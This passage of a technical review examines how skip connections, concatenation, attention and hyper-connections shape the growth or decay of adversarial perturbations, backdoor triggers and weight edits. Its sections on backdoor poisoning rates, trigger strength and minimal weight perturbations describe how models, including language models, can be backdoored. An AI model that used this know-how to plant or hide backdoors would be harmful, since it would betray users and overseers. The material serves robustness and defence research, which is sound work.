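# How neural-network architecture affects the spread and survival of small adversarial perturbations

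## How a small change travels through a network, and the claim about skip connections

An adversarial perturbation is a small change made to a neural network's input, training data or weights in order to alter what the network does. The best-known example is a pattern added to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice but makes an image classifier mislabel the photograph. Researchers have attributed this weakness to the data, the training method, or the architecture, meaning the way the network's layers connect. One architectural explanation concerns skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with the layer's output. According to this explanation, skip connections preserve small changes as they pass through the network, while a simple stack of layers gradually weakens them. Most large models in use today have skip connections, so if the explanation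 is right, they have a built-in weakness.

### Layers, Jacobians and gain

A network computes its output in steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and adds a constant to each result. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer of an image classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

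Now add a small change δ to a layer's input x. If δ is small enough, the output changes in proportion:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

Here J is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The layer's gain for a perturbation δ is the length of Jδ divided by the length of δ, so a gain of 2 doubles the perturbation's length. Gain depends on the perturbation's direction as well as on the layer, so the same layer can double one perturbation and erase another that points in a different direction. Over a stack of layers, the Jacobians multiply, and the total gain is the product of the perturbation's gains at each layer.

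The proportional rule is only an approximation, because a large enough change pushes some ReLUs across zero, which changes J. It can be very accurate for small changes. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added changes of various sizes to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model's internal representation of one token (a word or piece of a word). In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance scaled as a power of its starting size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993, where exact proportionality would give 1.

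### Plain, residual, dense and transformer designs

In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it and computes y = f(x). The VGG family of image classifiers is the usual example. A perturbation has only one route through such a network, and every layer multiplies it.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, took a plain network of 34 layers and added links that carry the input of each pair of layers around the pair. The result, a ResNet, consists of residual blocks, and each block outputs

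y = x + F(x)

where F, the branch, is whatever the bypassed layers compute. The Jacobian of the block is I + J_F, with I the identity matrix, so a perturbation δ comes out as δ + J_F δ: an untouched copy, plus the branch's response to it. He and his co-authors had a training problem in mind, not security. Without the links, their 34-layer network made more errors on the ImageNet photograph collection than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%); with them it made fewer (25.0% against 27.9%). They also found that the layers inside the branches generally had smaller outputs than the corresponding plain layers, and smaller still in deeper networks. In a block like that, the copy tends to dominate.

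A few months later He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote out what happens over many blocks. The final output is a sum,

x₀ + F₀(x₀) + F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + …

whereas a plain network, if one ignores its nonlinear steps, multiplies x₀ by one weight matrix after another. The training gradient, which runs backwards from the loss, splits in the same way into a direct term and a term that passes through the weights. A sum that still contains the original input looks like an obvious place for a perturbation to survive.

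The direct term carries δ unchanged only if the skip connections copy their inputs exactly. If each one instead multiplies its input by a number λ, the direct term picks up a factor of λ at every block. When He and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in all 54 blocks of a 110-layer network, training failed. When they also halved the branches, training worked but ended at 12.35% error, against 6.61% with exact copies. The original ResNet doesn't make exact copies either, since it applies a ReLU after each addition and changes the size of the signal at a few blocks. Even with exact copies, a later branch could respond to δ with something close to −δ, which would cancel it.

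DenseNet, another family of image classifiers, joins signals instead of adding them. Inside a block, as *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) describes the design, the output of each layer goes to every layer that follows. The k-th layer computes

xₖ = H([x₀, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁])

where the square brackets place the earlier outputs side by side. *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) labels the two kinds of link additive and concatenative. The difference matters for a perturbation. In a ResNet a later block can subtract it from the shared signal. In a DenseNet the perturbed copy sits intact beside the newer outputs until the end of the block, where a transition layer compresses everything, although later layers may give that copy very little weight. U-Net, a design common in medical imaging, also joins early outputs to much later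 layers.

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is a residual network with a normalization step on the way into each branch:

y = x + F(Norm(x))

F alternates between self-attention, which mixes information across tokens, and a feed-forward network, which handles each token separately. Norm divides x by the typical size of its entries, so a perturbation entering the branch is divided by that size too, and loses the part that points along x. The skip connection, which Jaca and colleagues credit with letting perturbations persist, carries that part forward. Here too the layer's Jacobian is the identity plus a remainder, and *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures how far a layer departs from simple pass-through by the size of the remainder relative to the whole Jacobian.

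All of these except the plain network are multi-path networks, meaning that a signal can take several routes from input to output. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) shows that the gradient in a residual network is a sum over all of these routes.

### Test inputs, training data and weights

An attacker who perturbs a test input changes only the input, not the trained model, and must stay within some limit, commonly a cap on how much any single pixel may change. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the loss depends on each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, trims the result back inside the limit and repeats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses 100 such steps and, when it examines what the resulting images are made of, counts only those that change the model's label. Robust accuracy measures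 how well a model withstands a stated attack, as the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly. The gradient that PGD follows runs backwards along the same connections that carry the perturbation forwards, so a skip connection could help an attacker both by preserving a perturbation and by making an effective one easier to find.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained model behaves normally on other images but assigns images with the trigger to the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of training data that the attacker alters. Some attackers can only slip in a few samples. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*,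 assume a much stronger attacker, to whom the victim hands over all of the training. The victim then accepts the finished model if its accuracy on validation data looks satisfactory.

Measuring a poisoning attack requires both the attack success rate on triggered inputs and the accuracy on clean inputs, because clean accuracy may stay the same even as the attack becomes more successful. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) trains a single quadratic neuron on synthetic data, 1% of which is poisoned. Increasing the trigger's strength from 1 to 5 raises the attack success rate from 8% to 70%, while clean accuracy stays at 93%.

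A backdoor trigger is also a perturbation of the test input, and one can trace it through the network by comparing each layer's output with and without it. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), a paper on disabling backdoors in running models, calls this difference the trigger displacement. Unlike in an ordinary test-time attack, the network was trained on poisoned data, and that training rewarded it for responding to the trigger. The architecture therefore does not fix in advance how much the network amplifies or shrinks the trigger's effect. For the claim that plain networks dilute poison to be true, they must still do so after many passes of this training.

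The third entry point is the weights, for an attacker who can edit a stored model or influence its updates. If the attacker changes a weight matrix W to W + ΔW, the disturbance begins at that layer as ΔW times the layer's input, and only later layers can amplify or shrink it. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) works out how small such a change can be and applies the result to backdoors. In its analysis, a skip connection before the altered layer is part of the fixed computation that produces the layer's input. The attack again succeeds if the model behaves as the attacker wants on chosen inputs and normally elsewhere, and a smaller ΔW is better.

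Adversarial training and gradient masking both complicate comparisons between architectures. In adversarial training, the developer perturbs the training inputs to raise the loss and trains the network on the results. This changes the gains, so a ranking of ordinarily trained networks may not hold for adversarially trained ones. In gradient masking, a network looks robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained by reinforcement learning keeps 75% accuracy under direct PGD, compared with 46% for one trained in the usual supervised way. The paper attributes the extra robustness to disrupted gradients. The difference might be much smaller under an attack that needs no gradients. Similarly, if skip connections supply cleaner gradients, a residual network could score worse than an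 equally fragile plain one.

### The claim

Hammoud and Ghanem noticed that networks without skip connections, such as VGG19, needed more poisoned data before a backdoor took hold. Their explanation, in the one-paragraph last appendix of their paper, is that "poison information dilutes as we move deeper and deeper in the network architecture". They suggest that residual and dense networks can retain this information through their skip connections. They infer this from attack success rates, and the appendix includes no measurements of the poison at successive layers.

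In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) consider a setting where many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server merges their updates. They describe skip connections as low-attenuation paths along which perturbations survive more easily, and say that perturbations often decay with depth in sequential stacks. They cite the papers that introduced ResNet and DenseNet for the claim about residual and dense networks, but cite nothing for the decay in sequential stacks. The ResNet paper is weak support because it contains no experiments on adversarial perturbations and its plain networks did not lose their signals. Those networks used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread, and He and colleagues concluded that "neither forward nor backward signals vanish".

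*(A)iSpy* (2026) uses skip connections to explain the opposite result. It describes an attack that sabotages training by injecting noise, and attributes VGG-16's larger accuracy losses to its lack of residual paths that could absorb the disturbance. Because skip connections have been used to explain both fragility and resilience, the explanation needs quantitative evidence.

### One number per layer

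Suppose each layer holds a single number and multiplies it by a constant. A plain network has twenty layers, each with gain 0.8. Then

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

and about 1.2% of a perturbation reaches the output. A residual network has twenty blocks, and the branch in each multiplies its input by some number between −0.05 and 0.05. Each block as a whole then has a gain between 0.95 and 1.05, and after twenty of them

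0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

so between 36% and 265% of the perturbation is left. Even at the bottom of that range the residual network preserves about thirty times as much as the plain one.

The strongest form of the claim depends entirely on the choice of 0.8 and 0.05. A plain layer that multiplies by 0.97 computes the same thing as a residual block whose branch multiplies by −0.03. Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, prove the corresponding result for simplified convolutional networks, with a ReLU after each layer and no batch normalization. Adding 1 to certain weights of the residual network gives the weights of a plain network that produces the same output for every input. If the two networks start with matching weights and matching penalties on large weights, they stay equivalent throughout training. The skip connection changes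 where training starts. The usual small random weights put a residual block close to a pure copy and a plain layer far from one, and in the networks that Yu and Tomasi examined, training moved the weights only a little by comparison. So trained residual networks may well tend to preserve small changes, but the architecture alone does not guarantee it.

Trained branches also don't have to stay small and harmless. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that when researchers inserted an artificial vector into a language model with skip connections, the vector's trace decayed exponentially over later layers.

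The larger problem with the example is that it leaves out the clean signal. Let the plain network classify by sign, with a positive output for one class and a negative output for the other. The clean input is 0.10 and the attacker adds −0.15. (In a real classifier the number to compare would be the margin between two class scores, which can be small even when the image as a whole is not.) After twenty layers the clean signal has shrunk to 0.00115 and the perturbation to −0.00173. Their sum is negative, so the label flips, exactly as it would have done had the network read the sign straight off the input. The relative perturbation, its size divided by the size of the clean signal, was 1.5 at the start and is 1.5 at the end:

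(0.8²⁰ × 0.15) / (0.8²⁰ × 0.10) = 0.15 / 0.10

The perturbation has shrunk by almost 99%, but the attack is just as effective because the signal has shrunk by the same factor. The residual network's decision flips at the same point, because its gains are all positive and act equally on signal and perturbation. The choice of architecture therefore makes no difference to the decision in this one-number example. A normalization step would divide by the size of the signal, scaling both the signal and the perturbation back up.

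Dilution protects a network only if the layers shrink the perturbation more than they shrink the evidence for the correct class. Real layers can do this because they process thousands of numbers with different gains in different directions, add constants, and apply nonlinear functions that affect some values more than others. We cannot tell from the absolute size of the perturbation at the last layer whether plain networks do this better than residual ones. Evaluating the claim about skip connections therefore requires asking separately whether the perturbation survives into the later layers, whether it grows relative to the clean signal, and whether it changes the decision.

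## Worst-case bounds on growth and survival

We can prove some limits on a network's gain without running any attacks. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gain a function can have between any two inputs. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 3, moving its input by a distance d in any direction moves its output by at most 3d. Some residual networks also have a lower limit on their gain, which is the closest the mathematics comes to proving that skip connections keep perturbations from vanishing. Lengths in this section are Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or 2-norm) unless otherwise stated.

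### The upper limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and also worked out an upper limit for plain networks. Suppose layer k has Lipschitz constant Lₖ, and feed the network two inputs that differ by δ. After the first layer the two signals are at most L₁‖δ‖ apart, after the second at most L₂L₁‖δ‖, and so on. The whole network therefore satisfies

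L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

Finding Lₖ for a typical layer is easy. The added constant cancels when the two signals are subtracted, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so only the weight matrix can amplify the difference. Its largest possible gain is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Like a ReLU, max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch of an image, cannot expand a difference.

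Szegedy and colleagues computed these bounds for AlexNet, an eight-layer plain image classifier from 2012. The first convolutional layer has a bound of 2.75, the other four have bounds between 7 and 11, and the last three layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product allows a gain of about 793,000, not counting the network's normalization steps, which can add factors of their own.

In a residual block, the two outputs differ by δ plus the difference between the branch's two responses. If the branch has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, the second part is at most Lᵢ‖δ‖ long, so the block's gain is at most 1 + Lᵢ and

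L ≤ (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂) … (1 + L_K)

The formulas alone don't show whether a plain or a residual network has the higher limit. If the residual branches had the same Lipschitz constants as the plain layers, the residual network's limit would be higher, since 1 + L exceeds L. But He and colleagues found that branches tend to have smaller outputs than plain layers, and a residual block whose branch has a constant of 0.1 has the same limit as a plain layer with a constant of 1.1. In both designs, the limit can grow exponentially with depth, as *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out for networks in general.

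Both limits are usually far too high. One reason is that consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product of the constants is 4, but together the layers multiply every vector by 0.2.

Nonlinear activations also loosen the bound. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) shows that the product of the layers' spectral norms may overestimate the Lipschitz constant by a further factor at every activation layer. For example, a network can compute |x| by sending x and −x through two ReLUs and adding the results. Its two weight matrices each have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, but at most one ReLU is active at a time and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Composing ten of these networks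 raises the bound to 1,024, while the true constant remains 1.

The residual formula assumes that every branch responds exactly in the direction of the perturbation. If the responses are perpendicular instead, the gain per block is √(1 + L²), by the Pythagorean theorem. For ten blocks with L = 0.1, the total gain is then 1.05, compared with the formula's upper bound of 2.59. Near-perpendicular responses are typical when weights are random and signals are high-dimensional.

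In two trained networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, perturbations in directions chosen by an attacker grew far more than random ones. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) measured the growth of the relative perturbation from the input to the layer before the final probabilities. The study used 16,500 ImageNet photographs and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The relative perturbation grew on average about 102-fold in AlexNet and 117-fold in VGG-19, with maxima of 651 and 825. Random perturbations of the same size grew less than 2-fold in AlexNet and about 3-fold in VGG-19.

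These averages are evidence against the idea that plain networks dilute every perturbation. In VGG-19, an adversarial perturbation grows more than a hundredfold relative to the signal between input and output. Some of this growth is due to selection, since DeepFool searches for perturbations that have a large effect on the output. Maheshwari and colleagues also suggest that skip connections may make a network more stable by reducing the magnitude of its weights, but they could not test this because neither of their networks has skip connections.

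### The lower limit

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, proved that a residual block has a floor under its gain if its branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Take two inputs a distance d apart. The skip connection on its own would leave them d apart, and the branch can pull them together by at most Ld. The outputs are therefore at least (1 − L)d apart. Multiplying over the blocks gives

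(1 − L₁)(1 − L₂) … (1 − L_K) ≤ gain ≤ (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂) … (1 + L_K)

For ten blocks with L = 0.1 the two ends are

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59

so at least about a third of any perturbation reaches the output. With every L below 1, no perturbation can vanish completely, because two different inputs always produce two different outputs. This also means that one can run the network backwards. Given a block's output y, start from a guess for x and repeatedly replace it with y − F(x). Each repetition shrinks the error by at least a factor of L, so the guesses converge on the original input.

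Plain layers have no such lower bound. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a plain layer can stretch a difference, but the layer may still shrink some differences to exactly zero. A ReLU does this to the difference between any two negative numbers, and a matrix with fewer rows than columns always does it to differences in some directions. A plain layer can preserve the size of every difference, for example if it is a rotation with no ReLU after it, but the plain connection pattern doesn't guarantee this.

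The lower bound on gain is a theorem that supports the claim about skip connections, but it is very weak when the branches are strong. Behrmann and colleagues trained classifiers with 54 residual blocks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each branch had three convolutions, and they rescaled each convolution to keep its spectral norm at about c or less. With c = 0.9, a branch's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Counting only the 54 residual blocks, this guarantees a gain between 2 × 10⁻³¹ and 7 × 10¹², a range too wide to be useful in practice. With c = 0.5, the range narrows to between 0.0007 and about 580, but the classification error is 8.71%, compared with 6.69% for the same architecture without the constraint.

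The actual networks behaved much better than these figures suggest. Behrmann and colleagues reconstructed images from the features of a network with c = 0.9, with imperceptible errors after 5 to 20 iterations per block. If the gain had been anywhere near 10⁻³¹, rounding errors would have destroyed the image.

The same procedure failed on ordinary ResNets with no limit on their branches when they were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even with 100 repetitions per block, and the paper concludes that these networks are not invertible. Networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, were invertible without any constraint. A skip connection therefore guarantees that a perturbation survives only if the branch is weak enough, and ordinary training on photographs can produce branches that are too strong.

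### Adding and joining

Joining signals, as DenseNet and U-Net do, changes the bounds. If a layer outputs both x and F(x), a perturbation δ comes out as δ in one part and the branch's response in the other. Neither part can cancel the other, because they occupy separate coordinates. By Pythagoras the gain is

√(‖δ‖² + ‖response‖²) / ‖δ‖

which lies between 1 and √(1 + L²). This floor of 1 holds for any branch, however strong. When a block adds the two, a branch with L = 1 or more can respond with −δ and erase the perturbation exactly.

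The table compares the two rules over ten layers. In the joined case, each layer takes everything before it as input and appends its own output.

| Branch constant L | Adding: lowest gain | Adding: highest gain | Joining: lowest gain | Joining: highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.59 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 1 | 19 |

Concatenation guarantees that more of a perturbation survives than residual addition does and, for the same L, has a smaller upper bound on growth. This difference matters because the claim treats residual and dense networks as one case. In a DenseNet, the survival guarantee ends at the transition layer, which is a plain layer with no positive lower bound on the perturbation's size.

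### Residual blocks that never expand

The limit of 1 + L treats the branch as an opponent that might always push in the worst direction. A designer who controls that direction can do much better. One simple method is to average instead of adding:

y = αx + (1 − α)F(x)

If a residual block weights its skip connection by α and its branch by 1 − α, with α between 0 and 1, its gain is at most α + (1 − α)L, where L bounds the branch's gain. The block therefore cannot enlarge a perturbation if L is at most 1. He and colleagues trained a network of this form with α = 0.5, but without limiting L, and its error was nearly twice that of the standard design.

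Meunier and colleagues (2022) keep the skip connection at full strength. Their convex-potential layer computes

y = x − (2 / ‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. To see why it never expands, take its Jacobian:

I − (2 / ‖W‖²) WᵀDW

D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖². The Jacobian, I − (2 / ‖W‖²)WᵀDW, is therefore symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so its gain is at most 1 in every direction. The branch subtracts the gradient of a convex function (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), so each layer takes a gradient-descent step on that function. The factor of 2 / ‖W‖² is the largest step size that guarantees no two points move further apart. The same argument works with a separate step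 size for each row of W, provided that the steps together keep the gain at or below 1, which gives later versions of the layer some freedom to make better use of the permitted gain.

The branch in this layer can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the general formula would allow a gain of 3 per layer. The true limit is 1, which means the layer never enlarges the difference between two inputs. The gain has no positive lower bound, so this residual layer can erase the difference even though its sum includes an exact copy of the input. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, it computes −|x|, which sends 1 and −1 to the same output.

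An upper limit for the whole network gives a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. Let m be the margin between the top class score and the runner-up. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can change the difference between two scores by at most √2 L‖δ‖, so the label is safe whenever

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L)

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which this radius exceeds a stated size. To certify robustness to perturbations of length up to 36/255, or about 0.14, a network with L = 1 needs a margin of 0.2. With AlexNet's bound of 793,000, even a margin of 10 would certify robustness only to perturbations shorter than 0.00001. As Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013, a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. Robust accuracy under an attack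 such as PGD is weaker evidence, because a better attack may still succeed.

The certificate depends on m / L, so shrinking the perturbation and the margin by the same factor leaves it unchanged, as in the one-number example.

### Networks as differential equations

Another way to control growth comes from treating depth as time. In the work of Haber and Ruthotto (2017) and others, a residual network is a numerical solution of a differential equation. The simplest method for solving such an equation, Euler's method, takes steps of size h:

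xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + h f(xₜ)

This is a residual block whose branch is h f. Splitting a fixed amount of change into ten blocks with L = 0.1 allows gains between 0.35 and 2.59, and splitting it into a hundred blocks with L = 0.01 allows gains between 0.366 and 2.70. As the number of blocks grows, the range approaches 1/e ≈ 0.37 to e ≈ 2.72. In the continuous version, two paths that start apart never meet. Behrmann and colleagues compare two one-dimensional networks, an ordinary ResNet in which paths cross and merge and an invertible one in which they stay separate.

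The differential equation also suggests which branches preserve a perturbation's length. Haber and Ruthotto used antisymmetric weight matrices, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. For such a matrix A, Aδ is always perpendicular to δ, so if we ignore nonlinear steps, the equation rotates a perturbation without changing its length. A real network takes finite steps of size h, so the length grows a little, by a factor of √(1 + h²‖Aδ‖²/‖δ‖²) per block. Ciccone and colleagues (2018) adjusted the design so that their residual networks, which reuse the same weights in every block, are asymptotically stable, meaning that small disturbances die out as depth increases. These networks have skip connections, but their branches are designed to produce the decay that the claim attributes to plain stacks.

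In a neural ODE, a network defines f and a numerical solver chooses the steps. The equation still allows a perturbation to grow by a factor as large as e raised to the power of the Lipschitz constant times the running time. Some researchers have claimed that neural ODEs are more robust than ordinary networks, but the fact that their paths never cross does not guarantee this. In one dimension, a perturbed path stays between its neighbours, which may themselves move far apart. With more dimensions, the path can go around them.

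Critics replied that part of the measured robustness was gradient masking. Many neural ODEs use a solver that adapts its steps to the input, which can make the gradients used by attacks such as PGD a poor guide to how the input affects the loss. A gain limit that follows from the equation would hold against any attack, but a high score under PGD alone may reflect the solver more than the gain.

### Attention

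The formulas so far assume that each layer has a Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that the standard self-attention layer in transformers has none that holds for all inputs. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, with weights computed from dot products between the vectors. A small change in one token can therefore shift weight between two others whose vectors are very far apart.

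Two tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. Let the first be 0 and the second c, and let attention use the numbers directly. The first token's dot products with both tokens are 0, so it gives them equal weight and outputs c/2. Now change the first token to a small number ε. Its dot product with the second token becomes εc, the weight on that token rises from 1/2 to about 1/2 + εc/4, and the output changes by about

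ε (c²/4 + 1/2)

The gain is 25.5 when c is 10 and about 2,500 when c is 100. No finite number covers every c.

Transformers normalize the signal before it enters the branch, which keeps c from growing without limit. But the normalization divides by the input's size, so its own gain can be very large when the input is close to zero. Designers add a small constant to prevent division by zero. If the step divides by √(mean square + 10⁻⁶), its gain near zero approaches 1,000. A worst-case limit for a transformer may therefore exist, but it is likely to be enormous, and multiplying it over dozens of layers makes it useless as a certificate. The floor can't be guaranteed for the same reason, since Behrmann's method needs a finite bound on the branch before it can scale the branch to below 1.

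Abdullaev, Tkachenko and Nguyen (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting*, propose a different residual rule for transformers:

Yₗ₊₁ = f(Yₗ) + (1 − t)Yₗ + tY₀

Part of the skip connection comes from the layer's own input and part, t, comes straight from the original input Y₀. They assume that every layer f has the same Lipschitz constant L and compare the upper limits on gain over n layers. The new limit divided by the usual one is, according to their theorem, roughly

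(1 − t/(L + 1))ⁿ

With L = 1, t = 0.5 and 12 layers, this is about 0.03, so the new rule appears to cut the possible growth of a perturbation by about 97%.

That figure compares two ceilings, and a lower ceiling doesn't imply a lower gain. The theorem also assumes a Lipschitz constant that standard attention lacks. And the formula goes wrong for weak branches. In the proof, the limit K on the gain follows the rule

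Kₗ₊₁ = (L + 1 − t)Kₗ + t

and the formula drops the final t. This is harmless if L is larger than t. With L = 0.1 and t = 0.5, however, the formula implies that after ten layers at most 0.6% of a perturbation survives, whereas the full rule gives a limit of 1.25. The missing term stands for the connection to Y₀, which delivers a fresh copy of the input perturbation to every layer.

In the experiments, they trained DeiT, a small transformer for image classification, with t starting at zero and adjusted during training. Under a PGD attack limited to 1/255 per pixel, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 43.87% to 45.27%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 71.97% to 72.22%. Under the same attack, accuracy for a second architecture, FAN, rose from 45.24% to 46.15%. Gains of about one percentage point under attack are compatible with the theorem, but they are much smaller than one might expect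 from a 97% cut in growth.

The same paper's argument about relative perturbations counts both for and against skip connections. Suppose attention acts as a filter that keeps a fraction α of the clean signal's length and a smaller fraction γ of the noise. Abdullaev and colleagues prove that, if the filtered signal still points roughly the same way, adding the input back gives a better signal-to-noise ratio than the input had. With α = 0.9, γ = 0.3 and no change of direction, the ratio improves by a factor of at least 1.9/1.3 ≈ 1.46. Without the skip connection, it would have improved by a factor of 0.9/0.3 = 3. They acknowledge that the filtered output can have the better ratio, and value the skip connection for preserving the signal's absolute size. So where layers remove noise, a skip connection slows its removal, which is roughly what the dilution claim says. However, an adversary would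 look for a perturbation that the filter doesn't remove.

### Several residual streams

Some recent language models widen the skip connection itself. Hyper-connections replace the single running signal with n parallel streams, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, writes its output back to them with another set of weights, and mixes the streams with an n × n matrix H:

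xₗ₊₁ = Hₗxₗ + h_postᵀ F(h_pre xₗ)

In an ordinary residual network, the direct term leaves a perturbation unchanged. Here it multiplies the perturbation by a series of mixing matrices, like a plain network without ReLUs, so the perturbation can grow or shrink without limit.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports growth in a model with 27 billion parameters trained at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers multiplied the mixing matrices together and took the largest sum of absolute values in any row or column of the product as the gain. It peaked at about 3,000, and the training loss jumped unexpectedly at around step 12,000. For four streams, this measure differs from the Euclidean gain by at most a factor of two, so the Euclidean gain must also have exceeded a thousand.

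Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes each H doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutations, which reorder the streams without changing a vector's length. An average of vectors of equal length can't be longer than they are, so H has a Euclidean gain of at most 1. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the limit holds at any depth. With this constraint, the peak gain, again measured by row and column sums, fell from about 3,000 to about 1.6.

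The model makes H approximately doubly stochastic by rescaling its columns and rows in turn, stopping after 20 rounds. Each round ends with the rows, so the row sums are exactly 1, but the largest column sum is 1.6. It would also be 1 if H were exactly doubly stochastic. A standard inequality limits the Euclidean gain to the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum, which here is √1.6 ≈ 1.26. *mHC-lite* points out that the remaining error can accumulate through the layers.

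How much of a perturbation survives in such a network depends on how it is spread over the streams. Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, split the signal into the average of the streams and the differences between them. At each layer, mixing leaves the average unchanged and multiplies the size of the differences by at most 1 − nδ, where n is the number of streams and δ here is the smallest entry of H. With four streams and a smallest entry of 0.02, this factor is 0.92, so at most about 8% of the differences remain after 30 layers.

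Suppose a perturbation of length 1 enters only one of four streams. Its average part has length 0.5 and its difference part about 0.87. After 30 such layers, the average part is still 0.5 and the difference part is at most 0.07, so about half of the perturbation survives along the direct path. If the network begins by copying the same input into every stream, an input perturbation has no difference part, and all of it survives along that path. Li and colleagues use the result to explain why the DeepSeek model's mixing matrices are nearly uniform when combined over 30 or more layers.

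These limits apply to the mixing step with H held fixed. In mHC the network computes H and the reading and writing weights from the signal, so a perturbation can alter them too. The branch can also amplify the perturbation. Its reading weights lie between 0 and 1 and its writing weights between 0 and 2. With four streams, a whole layer can therefore have a gain of up to 1 + 8L, even with H and these weights held fixed.

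Xie and colleagues developed mHC to make training stable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopted it for the same reason, reporting that training with unconstrained hyper-connections was often unstable. The experiments by Xie and colleagues measure loss, gradients and benchmark scores but include no attacks, so the drop from 3,000 to 1.6 does not show that models with mHC are harder to attack.

A non-expansive mixing step may not be enough to keep even training stable. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the normal learning rate as a stress test. With the constrained mixing of mHC, gradient spikes reached about 1.9 million. When they removed the mixing, so that each stream carried only its own content forward, gradients stayed bounded. In 30-billion-parameter models, the two versions had the same loss, and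 their average benchmark scores were 62.9 with constrained mixing and 62.8 without. Removing the mixing also removes the decay that Li and colleagues describe, so the direct path carries every perturbation forward at full strength, whichever streams it is in.

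## Average behaviour in random networks

The limits in the previous section hold for every perturbation and every setting of the weights, so they are very loose. Theorists estimate what usually happens by giving a network random weights and calculating averages. Training normally starts from random weights, so the results describe a network before it has learned anything, and some also predict whether it can learn.

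### Order and chaos in plain networks

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) developed a mean-field theory of plain networks in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Mean-field theory replaces every average over a layer's neurons with its expected value. In a layer of N neurons, they draw the weights and biases (added constants) from bell curves with mean zero, with variance σ_w²/N for the weights and σ_b² for the biases. A neuron's input is then a sum of many small random terms, so in a wide layer it also follows a bell curve, and its variance q is enough to describe the size of the signal.

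Take tanh, a smooth nonlinear function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In a tanh network q often settles within about four layers. From then on, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small random perturbation by, on average,

χ = σ_w² × (average of φ′(z)²)

where φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function and z ranges over the bell curve of variance q. Large weights raise χ, and neurons on the flat parts of the tanh curve lower it. Since χ is a squared gain, fifty layers with χ = 0.9 leave about 7% of a perturbation's length, and fifty layers with χ = 1.1 make it about 11 times longer.

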